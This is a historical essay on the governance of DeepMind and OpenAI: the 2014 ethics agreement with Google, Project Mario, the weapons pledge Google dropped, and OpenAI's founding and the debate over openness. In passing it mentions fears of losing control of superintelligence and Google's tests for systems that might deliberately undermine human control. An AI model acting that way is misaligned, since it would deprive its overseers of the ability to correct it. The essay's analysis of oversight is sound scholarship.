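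The board would also need somebody to decide that AGI had arrived. Suppose DeepMind built a program that wrote excellent software and passed medical exams but couldn't run a corner shop for a month. Legg might call it AGI, while Google's lawyers would have a strong reason to disagree if the product was profitable. If the board made the decision, its members would be tempted to declare a product AGI so that they could take it over. Outside judges would help if both sides had agreed on a test in advance, but researchers in 2013 couldn't agree on what intelligence was.

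AGI might also be developed in pieces. A learning method that DeepMind invented in 2016 could be running in Google's search engine and data centres long before anyone recognised it as an important part of AGI, and by then a board would find it hard to take back. Hodson's phrase "core AGI technology" may have covered such early pieces, or only the finished system. It apparently did not cover anything that Google's other AI researchers built. Google could therefore have fully honoured the Agreement and still developed AGI outside DeepMind, with no board in charge of it.

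DeepMind would also have trouble enforcing the Agreement against its own owner. It was a separate company when it signed, but after the sale Google was its only shareholder. Under English company law, a sole shareholder can vote to remove and replace a company's directors, whatever the directors' own contracts say. If Google broke the Agreement, DeepMind's directors would have to sue a company that could remove them for it. Any damages they won would go to a business that Google owned. A court order forbidding Google to use the technology would be much more useful, but someone at DeepMind would still have to ask for it. Google could also appoint directors who would agree to cancel the Agreement.

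Good lawyers have ways around these problems. The founders could have signed as individuals, which might have let them sue even after losing their jobs. An independent trust could have held the patents and the code. DeepMind could also have issued a special share with a veto, as British governments did when they wanted to keep some control over companies they were privatising. Hodson's source believed that the Agreement gave DeepMind "solid legal backing", which would make sense if it used one of these devices. The text has never been made public, so the most important fact about the Agreement, whether anyone could enforce it against Google's wishes, is unknown.

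Hassabis had a more practical way to enforce the conditions: he could threaten to resign. Many of DeepMind's researchers felt more loyalty to him and his mission than to Google, and Hodson argues that this gave him considerable power over his only shareholder. If Google had seized the technology and Hassabis had left, much of his staff might have followed him to Facebook or Apple. But the founders had a financial reason to stay. They would collect their full payment from the sale only if they stayed for some years, and a source close to the company told Hodson that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had pushed the date back by two more. Hassabis's shares were probably worth around £100m. The threat would also become less effective once AGI existed, because a company with a machine that can do AI research has less need of the people who built it.

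Even a perfectly enforceable Agreement would have dealt with only part of AI risk. It settled who would hold the technology, which matters if the fear is misuse by a company or government. It would have done little about loss of control, the advocates' main fear, because a superintelligence would be no safer in the founders' hands than in Google's. The board could have insisted on more testing or delayed the technology's use, but to do that well, it would have needed to know which tests to run. That required research, which a contract could not replace.

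### What the press made of it

Reporters in January 2014 did not know about the Agreement. They knew that Google had bought a secretive company and promised it an ethics board, and many found this funny. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* included the line "So we're good! Nothing to worry about here." The article said it was unclear who would be on the board or when Google would consult it, and that DeepMind, which had mostly worked on games and e-commerce, didn't seem very sinister. But it ended by welcoming the idea, arguing that people need to oversee the decisions they hand over to machines.

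Bosker (2014) opened her Huffington Post article, *An Ethics Board Could Be Humanity's Salvation*, by saying that robot overlords were almost certainly coming and that Google could at least make them merciful. She quoted Legg's view, from a 2011 interview with Kruel, that human extinction would probably happen eventually and that technology would likely play a part. She thought this sounded like something a "ranting survivalist" would say and was surprised to hear it from a prize-winning computer scientist. Although she joked about the danger, she gave it more space than a business report on the sale would have.

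In *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, published in Forbes, the philosophers Lin and Selinger (2014) listed the wilder theories, including one that Google, which had just bought seven robotics companies in a month, wanted to build something like Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. They asked what worried DeepMind so much that it had insisted on a board. They thought the board might be an ordinary precaution or a last desperate attempt to prevent human extinction. They also explained why companies usually avoid this kind of scrutiny. A firm that looks into problems the law doesn't require it to consider can no longer plausibly claim ignorance, and it may give people new grounds to sue. This makes Google's agreement more surprising and may help to explain why Google said so little about it.

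Lin told Re/code that the board should merely raise issues that software designers might not have thought of. A machine-learning researcher, whom Re/code didn't name, thought the board smacked of "self-aggrandizement" and that the field was a very long way from needing to worry about the ethics of AI. One anonymous remark doesn't show what the whole profession thought, but this one matches what Horvitz and Selman's panel had concluded five years earlier.

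The advocates knew little more than the journalists did. MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, told its supporters about a "rumored" ethics board and recommended the Forbes article as the best coverage. It reassured them that Legg took the risks seriously and was far from the only person at DeepMind who did. On LessWrong, in a discussion titled *google may be trying to take over the world*, one member hoped that Google would slow down dangerous AI by buying AGI companies and having their programmers work on smart cars. Another supposed that Legg and Tallinn would talk to Google about their fears. Tallinn and Legg were the advocates' best connection to the deal, but private advice from a small shareholder was a weak safeguard.

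### A secret precedent

If Hodson's source was right, one of the world's largest companies had accepted in a binding document that AGI might need special control. Advocates such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom had never achieved anything like it. They had only arguments, whereas DeepMind's founders could demand it because they had a company that Google wanted to buy. On the narrow question of who could get a company to take AI risk into account, this is strong evidence that the builders were better placed than the advocates.

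The agreement did much less to make AI researchers, governments or the public recognise the danger. Because the contract wasn't public, other companies couldn't copy it and ministers couldn't question whether it was strong enough. The leak did bring Legg's warning to a much wider audience, largely because Google had just paid hundreds of millions of dollars for his company. But readers saw the warning alongside jokes about robot overlords, and Google published nothing to help them take it more seriously.

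In 2014 Google appointed experts to advise it on the European "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask search engines to remove certain results about them. It named the panel's members and held meetings in public. Google was more secretive about its AI board. When Mizroch asked Suleyman about the board in June 2015, Suleyman wouldn't say who was on it, how Google chose them or what powers they had. He said he had raised the same objection to the secrecy with Page and that Google would make the board public "in due course". "Fundamentally we remain a corporation", he added.

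Suleyman had pushed hardest for the board, yet at the same London event he called existential risk "a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues". He compared AI to washing machines and tractors, as a tool that people would control and limit. He may have been sincere, but his audience could not have known that DeepMind had reportedly signed a contract about who would control AGI.

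## What became of the conditions after the purchase

The safety board that Google had promised DeepMind met for the first time in August 2015, about nineteen months after the sale became public. Musk, a member, hosted the meeting at SpaceX.

### One meeting at SpaceX

Isaacson's biography of Musk lists the others present as Hassabis, Page, Eric Schmidt (then Google's chairman), Reid Hoffman (a co-founder of LinkedIn), and a few more. This was an odd group to supervise Google, because Page and Schmidt would have been judging their own company's plans, and Musk and Hoffman were rich investors with other interests in technology.

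Metz and colleagues write that Suleyman warned the group that the public would blame Google when AI took people's jobs. Schmidt thought the worry overblown, and Page expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed. The members disagreed even more about superintelligence, which Musk feared would wipe out humanity, an attitude Page thought speciesist. The board apparently had no procedure for reaching decisions despite these disagreements, and nothing definite to decide. Musk's chief of staff at the time told Isaacson that Musk came away thinking the board was worthless and that Google had no intention of limiting its own power.

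According to Metz and colleagues, the board never had a second meeting. By December Musk and Hoffman were both backing OpenAI, a direct competitor, and Google could hardly go on showing them DeepMind's plans. (Whether the meeting helped to push Musk into OpenAI is a separate question.)

### Questions about a secret board

In January 2016, five months after the meeting, a Guardian reporter asked Hassabis at a press conference whether DeepMind would publish anything about the board. "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well," he replied. He said the board was internal and that its main purpose for the moment was to educate its members. The newspaper reported in *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* that this was the only on-the-record answer it had received after asking DeepMind and Google about the board several times since the sale. In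 2017 DeepMind still wouldn't name the members or confirm that they had met. A spokesperson said DeepMind needed independent experts from outside AI and it took a long time to bring them up to speed.

Hassabis's answer is hard to reconcile with a board that had met once and would never meet again. He may have hoped to revive it with new members, which would fit the talk of educating people. He may also have meant a different body, such as the one that Hodson says included all three founders. Either way, the Guardian's readers could reasonably have thought that someone was overseeing DeepMind's work on AGI, though there may have been no oversight at the time.

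Two prominent advocates, Bostrom and Tallinn, were more patient than the newspaper. Both gave Google credit for its promise of a board, though neither knew whether Google had kept it. Bostrom told the Guardian that a board concerned with long-term issues should be set up well rather than quickly, and that he couldn't think of another small company that had got its buyer to accept such a mechanism. Tallinn said that the promise of a neutral board had helped persuade DeepMind, but added that he wasn't privy to the negotiations.

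DeepMind was far more open about a second panel, which Suleyman set up to review its work with British hospitals. The company published the members' names, including the editor of the *Lancet*, and they first met in June 2016. They were unpaid and free to criticise DeepMind in public, but they had little formal power. Hodson reports that one member, Mike Bracken, asked Suleyman to give the panel the powers of non-executive directors, and that Suleyman scoffed. DeepMind said it did not recall the incident. Bracken quit in December 2017 because he thought the panel was more for show than for oversight. The panel's head, Julian Huppert, argued that members' freedom to speak openly made its governance more radical than Bracken had expected.

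In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb DeepMind's health division, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. Two years earlier Suleyman had written that DeepMind would "at no stage" link patient data to Google's accounts, products or services. DeepMind said that no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent and that the change didn't allow Google to use the data in other products. The panel could complain about the takeover but had no vote on it.

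### Project Mario

The founders had meanwhile been looking for something stronger than an advisory board. In 2015 they began Project Mario, their talks with Google about semi-independence. Mallaby (March 2026) gives the most detailed account of these talks.

In August 2015 Google announced that it would become one of several companies under a new parent, Alphabet. Page would run Alphabet, and Sundar Pichai, until then in charge of Google's products, would run Google. Other Alphabet companies were to have their own chief executives, so a request for a similar arrangement for DeepMind, with its own board, was reasonable and well timed.

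The founders proposed a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independent of both. A majority required five votes, so neither company could win alone. As sole owner, Google could insist on putting a powerful new system into its search engine even if DeepMind's directors thought it unsafe. Under the proposal, Alphabet's three directors would have had to persuade two of the three independent members.

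The scheme therefore depended on who chose the outsiders. If Alphabet could veto candidates, it could keep out anybody likely to oppose it. For the scheme to work, Alphabet would also have to give up its right, as sole shareholder, to dismiss the directors. Without these limits on Alphabet's power, the board would have been little better than the one that met at SpaceX.

In 2016 the two sides got as far as a term sheet, a usually non-binding document that sets out the main points of a deal before lawyers draft the contract. Pichai resisted the plan, and he had good commercial reasons to. In March of that year DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in a match that Hodson says 280m people watched. Pichai was saying publicly that Google would put AI first. Google had given up little in the concession of 2014, but after AlphaGo the founders were asking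 it to share control of its most famous researchers.

DeepMind's founders next planned to leave Google. They hoped to raise $5bn, of which Hoffman pledged $1bn. Metz and colleagues write that the founders tried to break away in 2017, that Google responded with higher pay and more shares for them and their staff, and that they stayed.

$5bn might well have been too little. DeepMind lost £477m (about $660m) in 2019. At that rate the money would have lasted less than eight years, and the cost of training AI systems was rising fast. Google also owned the company, so unless it agreed to sell, the founders could leave only by resigning and starting again without their code or patents, not knowing how many colleagues would follow. Even so, Hoffman's pledge alone was more than Google had paid for DeepMind. The founders' threat was more credible than in 2013, but Google had much more to lose by giving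 in.

A new plan in 2018, which collapsed, would have kept Google's money but loosened its control of DeepMind. Google would have provided $15bn, about half of Alphabet's profit that year and more than 20 times what it had paid for DeepMind. This would have solved the founders' main difficulty, that nobody else could easily pay for their research. But the terms were worse for Google, which would have been funding a laboratory whose most valuable invention it might not control.

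Talks continued until the spring of 2021. Parmy Olson broke the news of their failure that May in The Wall Street Journal's *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy*. By then the founders had suggested giving DeepMind the legal structure of a nonprofit because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google answered that this made no sense after all the money it had put in, according to The Verge's summary of Olson's report, *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. DeepMind said only that it had explored different structures over the years and still had "operational autonomy".

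Page's departure probably hurt the founders' chances. He was the closest Hassabis had to a sympathetic boss. In December 2019 he handed Alphabet to Pichai, who had resisted the plan from the start, and this made any private understanding between Hassabis and Page much less useful.

### Google's executives take over the reviewing

In April 2021, Hassabis told his staff on a video call that the effort was over. He also said that an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses, according to Fudzilla, a technology news site that relayed the Journal's story. The board, Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, included Suleyman, who had moved from DeepMind to Google.

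The council had an advantage over the SpaceX board, since its members worked at Google and could presumably find out what was happening there. It could also stop a project. But the founders had asked for a board on which Alphabet held three of nine seats, and they got one dominated by people whose careers and shares depended on Google. Suleyman left Google less than a year later, in January 2022.

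This history is hard to reconcile with the "solid legal backing" that Hodson's anonymous source saw in the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. In Mallaby's account, the founders repeatedly asked for that kind of protection and never got it. The two accounts could both be true, because the Agreement covered AGI, which didn't exist, while Project Mario was about the whole company. But founders with an enforceable right to control the most important thing their company might ever make would have had much less need to raise $5bn and leave. They had read the contract, so their behavior is better evidence of its strength than an anonymous description. Hodson's source may have been repeating what the founders believed in 2014, or trying to reassure DeepMind's staff, many of whom cared about the company's independence.

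Nobody has reported that the two companies cancelled the Agreement, so it may still exist, but it has become harder to apply. In April 2023 Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain, its other leading AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of the new group, as Fortune (2023) reported. OpenAI had released ChatGPT five months earlier. Millicosm quotes Hassabis as telling Mallaby, "This is wartime". The merger made him more powerful inside Google than ever, but a contract over DeepMind's core AGI technology depends on people being able to tell DeepMind's technology from Google's. The merged group builds Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, and it would be very hard to say which parts of it belong to which old laboratory.

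### The pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google's promise in 2014 to keep DeepMind's work out of military hands was private. Its best-known public pledge resulted from employee protests in 2018 against Project Maven, under which the company's AI helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Several employees resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Pichai then published AI principles that listed uses Google would not pursue. According to DatacenterDynamics, these included weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms.

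On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP, noted that Pichai had attended President Trump's inauguration a few weeks before. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the decision in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing to lead in it, and that democracies should win. They argued that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

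This argument is reasonable, since if AI is going to matter in war, a blanket refusal by one American company may just leave the work to others with fewer scruples. But the change made it much harder to hold Google to its word. Under the old principles, an outsider who learned that Google was helping to build a weapon could say that it had broken its promise. Hassabis and Manyika replaced the list with Google's own assessment of whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh" its risks. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, called the new wording vague in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). In its progress report a year later, Google (2026) wrote that the revised principles still guided its work.

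Hassabis, who had reportedly obtained the 2014 promise himself, was now defending the end of a similar one. As Google became more permissive about who used its AI, it also said more about the danger of losing control of it. In the same post, Hassabis and Manyika announced new rules for testing Google's most advanced models, including a section on systems that might deliberately undermine human control.

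In April 2026, Google amended a contract with the Pentagon to let the military use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. According to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, the contract bars autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight, but denies Google the right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a report that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. OpenAI, by contrast, said it kept full discretion over its own safety settings. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, publicly complained that Google was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

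Gemini is DeepMind's main product. If the 2014 promise was still in force, this contract seems to break it, because both published versions ruled out military purposes. Google may have thought the promise had expired, or that it covered only the technology DeepMind had when Google bought it.

Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the deal. A protest in 2018 had led Google to end its work on Maven, but Fortune (2026) reported that management did not give in this time. The founders' informal power had rested partly on their researchers' loyalty, and in 2026 Google evidently thought it could annoy many of those researchers without serious harm to itself.

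Google still turns down some military work. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reports that in February 2026, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100m Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. So the company's own reviewers can sometimes stop a project, but they don't have to explain why they stop or approve one.

### A seat at the table

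Hassabis and Suleyman now describe the years of governance talks as futile. According to Mallaby, they have come to prefer personal influence, which means being present when a company makes its decisions.

There are good reasons to think a chief executive can do more for safety than an outside board. An outside board may meet four times a year and know only what the company tells it, so that it hears about a risky system only after engineers have spent months building it and the marketing department has picked a launch date. A chief executive can put more people on safety research or delay a model without asking anybody to interpret a contract. Hassabis had that kind of power over DeepMind's research for most of the years since 2014, while the safety board never had it.

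Mallaby also objects to boards because outside directors have skewed incentives. Unlike the founders, they have not staked their careers on the company. Few people will notice if a director blocks a harmless product, but approving one that causes a disaster could ruin his reputation, so he may be too cautious. Or he may have interests elsewhere, since people who know enough about AGI to supervise it usually have a stake in it. Musk, an outside member of DeepMind's safety board, was helping to start a competitor within months.

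That is a fair objection to careless appointments, but it doesn't show that insiders are better placed. Their incentives are skewed too, often towards releasing a product before a competitor does. Mallaby told Axios that the classic criticism of Hassabis is that he is so consumed with winning the race that it "distorts DeepMind's mission", though he added that this was typical of successful founders. Hospitals and banks have long had outside directors despite similar problems, which they manage with conflict-of-interest rules and by paying directors for their time. Google and DeepMind held one meeting, with some of the busiest men in America, and never tried the board of nine. They have shown that a board without powers doesn't work, which is a much narrower conclusion than the founders draw.

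Critics of the founders' new position say that outsiders cannot check personal influence. Hassabis may have talked Pichai out of several reckless decisions since 2021 or out of none, and the public record would look about the same. Hassabis and Suleyman also have an obvious reason to believe that their presence makes a difference, since that belief justifies their having stayed in the industry after failing to get the safeguards they had said were necessary.

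Influence of this kind can also shrink without anyone breaking a promise. On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Hassabis would step down as DeepMind's chief executive and become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (Bonk, 2026) reports that DeepMind had not had a separate chairman before. Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) says that Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai. NDTV Profit's *Demis Hassabis To Step Down As Google DeepMind CEO* says that he reports to Hassabis, but Bonk and Axios agree with Nolan, so NDTV Profit is probably wrong.

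Pichai told employees that the new job would let Hassabis put his full attention on "actively shaping the future of AGI". A chief scientist with a Nobel Prize and access to the chief executive could have more influence on the large questions than a manager busy with product launches. But Hassabis no longer runs the laboratory, and his successor reports to Pichai. Hassabis wrote to his staff that AGI was "close at hand", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). He and his co-founders had wanted a board for this moment, but neither he nor Pichai is reported to have mentioned one.

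Another departure announced that day resembled Project Mario. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with several colleagues to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. Dean said that being outside a public company would leave his team free to make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest. Nolan reports that Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply computing power. DeepMind's founders had sought much the same combination of Google's resources and freedom from its control. Google presumably found this combination easier to grant to a new company than to a laboratory it already owned and depended on.

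By the autumn of 2026, most of the formal outside checks on DeepMind came from arrangements that covered several companies. In May it agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, test its models before release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. This may be more useful than the safety board was, because government testers examine the models themselves, sometimes with safeguards removed. But they mainly look for threats to national security, and their job doesn't cover the question of who should control AGI.

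On 29 September Pichai and the heads of five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company is to hire an external auditor for its safeguards and name an independent board committee to receive the results. There is no common auditor or set testing method, and the companies will work out the standards among themselves (Kumari, *US AI accord*).

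That committee is the closest Alphabet has come to creating the body DeepMind's founders asked for. It will get reports from someone outside the company, but its members will be Alphabet directors. Shareholders elect those directors, and Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin hold about half the votes.

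## Why OpenAI was founded in 2015

While DeepMind's founders were asking Google to limit its control over AGI, Sam Altman and Elon Musk were planning a laboratory independent of Google. Many of their emails are now public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 and both sides released correspondence. The emails are better evidence of what the founders wanted than their later interviews, but lawyers chose many of them to help win the case, and the founders made many decisions by phone.

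### Altman's essays and his emails to Musk

In early 2015 Altman was running Y Combinator (YC), a company that invests in start-ups. His blog post *Technology predictions* listed experts' badly wrong predictions, such as Ernest Rutherford's about atomic energy. The last entry was the claim that superhuman machine intelligence is ridiculous, which Altman attributed to many otherwise smart people in 2015. He explained why he disagreed with them in two essays on the same page of his blog.

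Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was a more certain danger but unlikely to kill everybody. He argued that a machine could do so without malice.

Altman had taken this argument fairly directly from the advocates. He recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject. He thanked several people for reading his drafts, including Karnofsky, Luke Muehlhauser (who then ran MIRI) and "especially" Dario Amodei, later of Anthropic.

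Altman wanted the United States and every other government to regulate AI. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without having to reveal how they worked. Past a certain point in development, developers would have to use computers cut off from the internet, and a person would have to approve each round of self-improvement. Governments would also pay for safety research. Altman wasn't very optimistic that such safeguards would prevent anything except accidental errors, but he thought superhuman AI was probably decades away and wanted the technical work to start immediately.

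On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether YC should start a Manhattan Project for AI and guessed that it could hire many of the 50 best researchers. He suggested that a nonprofit could hold the technology for the world, while the staff would earn what a successful start-up pays. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

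Altman sent Musk a fuller plan on 24 June, and Musk replied, "Agree on all". Under the plan, the laboratory would try to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which Altman thought was the safest version of the future. Safety should be "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, would decide. The researchers would get shares in YC, so their wealth wouldn't depend on what they built.

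Altman had also been preparing a public letter on regulation. He still wanted regulation, but he now proposed to release the letter only after the laboratory was running, and he offered to leave Musk's name off it.

Greg Brockman joined the plan after leaving Stripe, a payments company. In *My path to OpenAI*, he recalled that the one problem he could imagine working on for the rest of his life was "moving humanity to safe human-level AI". A colleague at Stripe sent him to Altman for advice. That summer, Altman and Musk had dinner in Menlo Park with Brockman, Ilya Sutskever (a leading researcher at Google) and several others. They discussed whether it was too late to start a lab that could compete with Google's. Brockman began recruiting soon afterward.

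### Musk's quarrel with Page

Musk gave a more personal explanation in a 2023 interview with Tucker Carlson. He said that OpenAI existed because of Larry Page, an old friend whose house he used to stay at. They would talk late into the night about AI, and Musk felt that Page wasn't taking AI safety seriously enough.

Their best-known argument took place at one of Musk's birthday parties. According to Metz and colleagues, Page described a future in which people would merge with machines and many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources, and the best would win. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", and Musk later said the insult was "the last straw". In Isaacson's version, Musk replied that he was indeed pro-human.

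Isaacson dates the quarrel to 2013, while Metz and colleagues place it at Musk's 44th birthday party in July 2015. The earlier date would help explain why Musk tried to buy DeepMind before Google could. If the later date is right, the quarrel can't have prompted the plan for OpenAI, because Altman had already proposed it and Musk had agreed. The two men may well have had the same argument more than once. On either date, the quarrel explains why Musk agreed to Altman's plan better than it explains where the idea came from.

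Page's opinion was also less unusual than Musk made it sound. In his essay on regulation, Altman wrote that superhuman AI might become "a descendent of humanity", and he counted this among the happier possibilities. He differed from Page mainly in thinking that people should fight to avoid being replaced.

Mallaby claims that Musk used what he learned at the August 2015 meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX to found OpenAI. Musk can't have got the idea there, since he had accepted Altman's plan in June. He may have learned something useful, such as how quickly DeepMind was progressing or how little the board could do, but none of the published emails from that autumn mentions the meeting. It is harder to answer the narrower complaint that Musk hosted a board meant to keep Google's own laboratory safe after agreeing to help build the first general AI before Google did. There is no report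 that he told the other members about the plan.

### The announcement and the billion dollars

By 20 November Altman was calling the project YC AI. He proposed a board of himself, Musk and Sutskever, who would elect two outsiders. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and the researchers' contracts would mention this rule. Musk objected that the laboratory should be independent of YC. He also thought paying researchers partly in YC shares would confuse their incentives, and suggested an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit.

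Two days later Musk proposed that the founders announce a funding commitment of $1bn, because he thought $100m would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He told Brockman that the commitment was real and that he would cover whatever others didn't provide.

The announcement was partly meant to recruit people. Musk told Altman on 8 December that its whole point was to attract top talent. On the morning of 11 December, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make massive counter-offers to everyone who had joined OpenAI. He suggested raising their pay by between $100,000 and $200,000 a year, and the day after the launch the founders raised salaries from $175,000 to $275,000.

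OpenAI (2015) introduced itself that afternoon as a nonprofit research company with Sutskever as research director, Brockman as chief technology officer, and Altman and Musk as co-chairs. Bengio was an adviser. OpenAI said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Nine donors, including Thiel, Reid Hoffman and Amazon's cloud-computing business, had committed a total of $1bn, though OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of this in the next few years.

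Brockman and Sutskever, who signed the announcement, wrote little about the danger. They said it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly", but they did not mention extinction, which Altman had opened with in his first essay. Brockman had told Musk that he wanted the message to appeal to AI researchers, or at least those he hoped to hire, and in 2015 talk of the end of humanity would have put many of them off.

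The published text differs slightly between copies. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced it the same day for the Future of Life Institute, with a promise to distribute AI as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". OpenAI's own page now has only "as possible". A blogger who quoted the sentence six days later also left out "safely", so if OpenAI changed the wording, it probably did so within a week. It seems more likely that OpenAI was tidying up a clumsy phrase than giving up on safety.

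OpenAI received far less than the $1bn it had announced. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts Musk's contribution at $38m, under 4 per cent of the sum he had offered to guarantee. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it had raised less than $45m from Musk and more than $90m from other donors, or roughly $130m in total. Nobody had promised to pay the whole billion at once, and Musk stopped giving after he fell out with his co-founders. Still, the announcement made OpenAI look much better protected from commercial pressure than it was. Even the full amount would have covered only about a year and a half of DeepMind's losses at their 2019 rate.

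### The case for another laboratory

The founders' reasoning depended on four claims:

- Nobody can stop people from developing advanced AI.
- Someone other than Google should build it first.
- The new laboratory would put safety first.
- AI is safest when power over it is widely distributed.

Altman didn't explain in his email why he thought AI was unstoppable, and he had given some reasons to doubt it in his essays, where he described conditions that would help a government slow AI down. He had written that a large, well-funded group was more likely to build superhuman AI than a lone inventor, that American companies would probably be involved, and that most such companies would obey the law. He also thought the United States was so far ahead in talent that a little regulation wouldn't hand the technology to another country.

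Probably nobody can stop AI forever, because knowledge spreads and computers get cheaper. But a delay of ten years would have been valuable to anyone who thought, as Altman did, that the necessary safety research had barely begun. In his defence, few politicians were interested in the subject in 2015, and he could start a laboratory without needing them to pass a law.

OpenAI's founders had good reasons to worry about Google, which had the money, the computers and, after it bought DeepMind, many of the best researchers. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He thought DeepMind probably had a more than 10 per cent chance of building a general AI within two or three years, which it did not do. But to justify starting OpenAI, the founders also needed to show that they would be safer than Hassabis,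 and in 2015 they mostly took this for granted. Hassabis had worried about superintelligence for longer than Altman had been writing about it, and he had at least obtained a promise of oversight.

Besides possibly speeding up a race, a newcomer could make things worse by helping a rival it never caught up with. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had since moved to Tesla, warned Musk about this in January 2018. If OpenAI couldn't seriously compete with Google but kept publishing its research, Google could copy every advance for free and use it on a far larger scale.

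The promise to put safety first was sincere but vague. Altman's proposed bylaw would have let the board veto the release of dangerous technology, but not its development. The founders also wanted quick results. Musk told them in February 2016 that OpenAI should achieve something significant within six to nine months, and that if it didn't hire the best people it would "get whipped by Deepmind". Wanting the best people was consistent with the promise, since a laboratory without good researchers can't make anything safe. But a laboratory that has to be first may think it has no time for testing.

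OpenAI did not address this conflict publicly until 2018, when it wrote in its charter that it was willing to join forces with another organisation that shared its values, to avoid a race in which safety suffered. It has never done so. In January that year Brockman told Musk that OpenAI was uniquely on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years, a prediction that turned out to be far too optimistic. If he believed it, he would have seen less reason to slow down.

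### The argument about openness

When Altman and Musk announced OpenAI, they explained to the journalist Steven Levy why they wanted AI to be widespread. Musk thought many AIs were probably better than a few. Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence, but said everyone would be able to use it, not only Google. Levy asked whether this would also help a villain he called Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most people are good and that many AIs would work to stop the occasional bad actor. He was more afraid of a single AI vastly more powerful than the rest, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong.

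Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog, Slate Star Codex, was read by many LessWrong members, replied within a week in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He thought the founders worried too much about who would use a superintelligence and too little about whether anybody could control it. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his system until he is confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the tests. Dr. Amoral will therefore win unless Dr. Good starts with an advantage.

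Suppose Dr. Good is two years ahead and needs eighteen months for testing. If he keeps his methods secret, he can finish the tests and still be first. If he publishes everything as he goes, Dr. Amoral can copy the design and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing, so the most careless person with enough computers decides how fast AI develops.

Alexander's objection is strongest if AI can go from weak to superhuman within months and is hard to control. He agreed that OpenAI's plan made sense if progress is slow and control is easy, since people could then correct many roughly equal systems as they went along. He couldn't say which was true, but he thought the founders were risking extinction to protect people from a monopoly, a much smaller evil that governments already knew how to deal with.

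Alexander was probably too relaxed about monopoly. A government might find it hard to break up a company whose AI ran its own army. He also didn't discuss how openness helps safety researchers outside the big companies, who can't look for faults in a system they aren't allowed to see. But Altman's answer to Levy assumed that people would control the many AIs that were supposed to stop Dr. Evil, an assumption the advocates doubted.

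On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court papers sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and warned him that publishing AI research might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders. Within an hour, Sutskever replied that if AI could suddenly take off and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, openness would help an unscrupulous person with an overwhelming amount of hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI. The "Open" in its name, he wrote, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it attracted recruits, and Musk replied "Yup" to his email.

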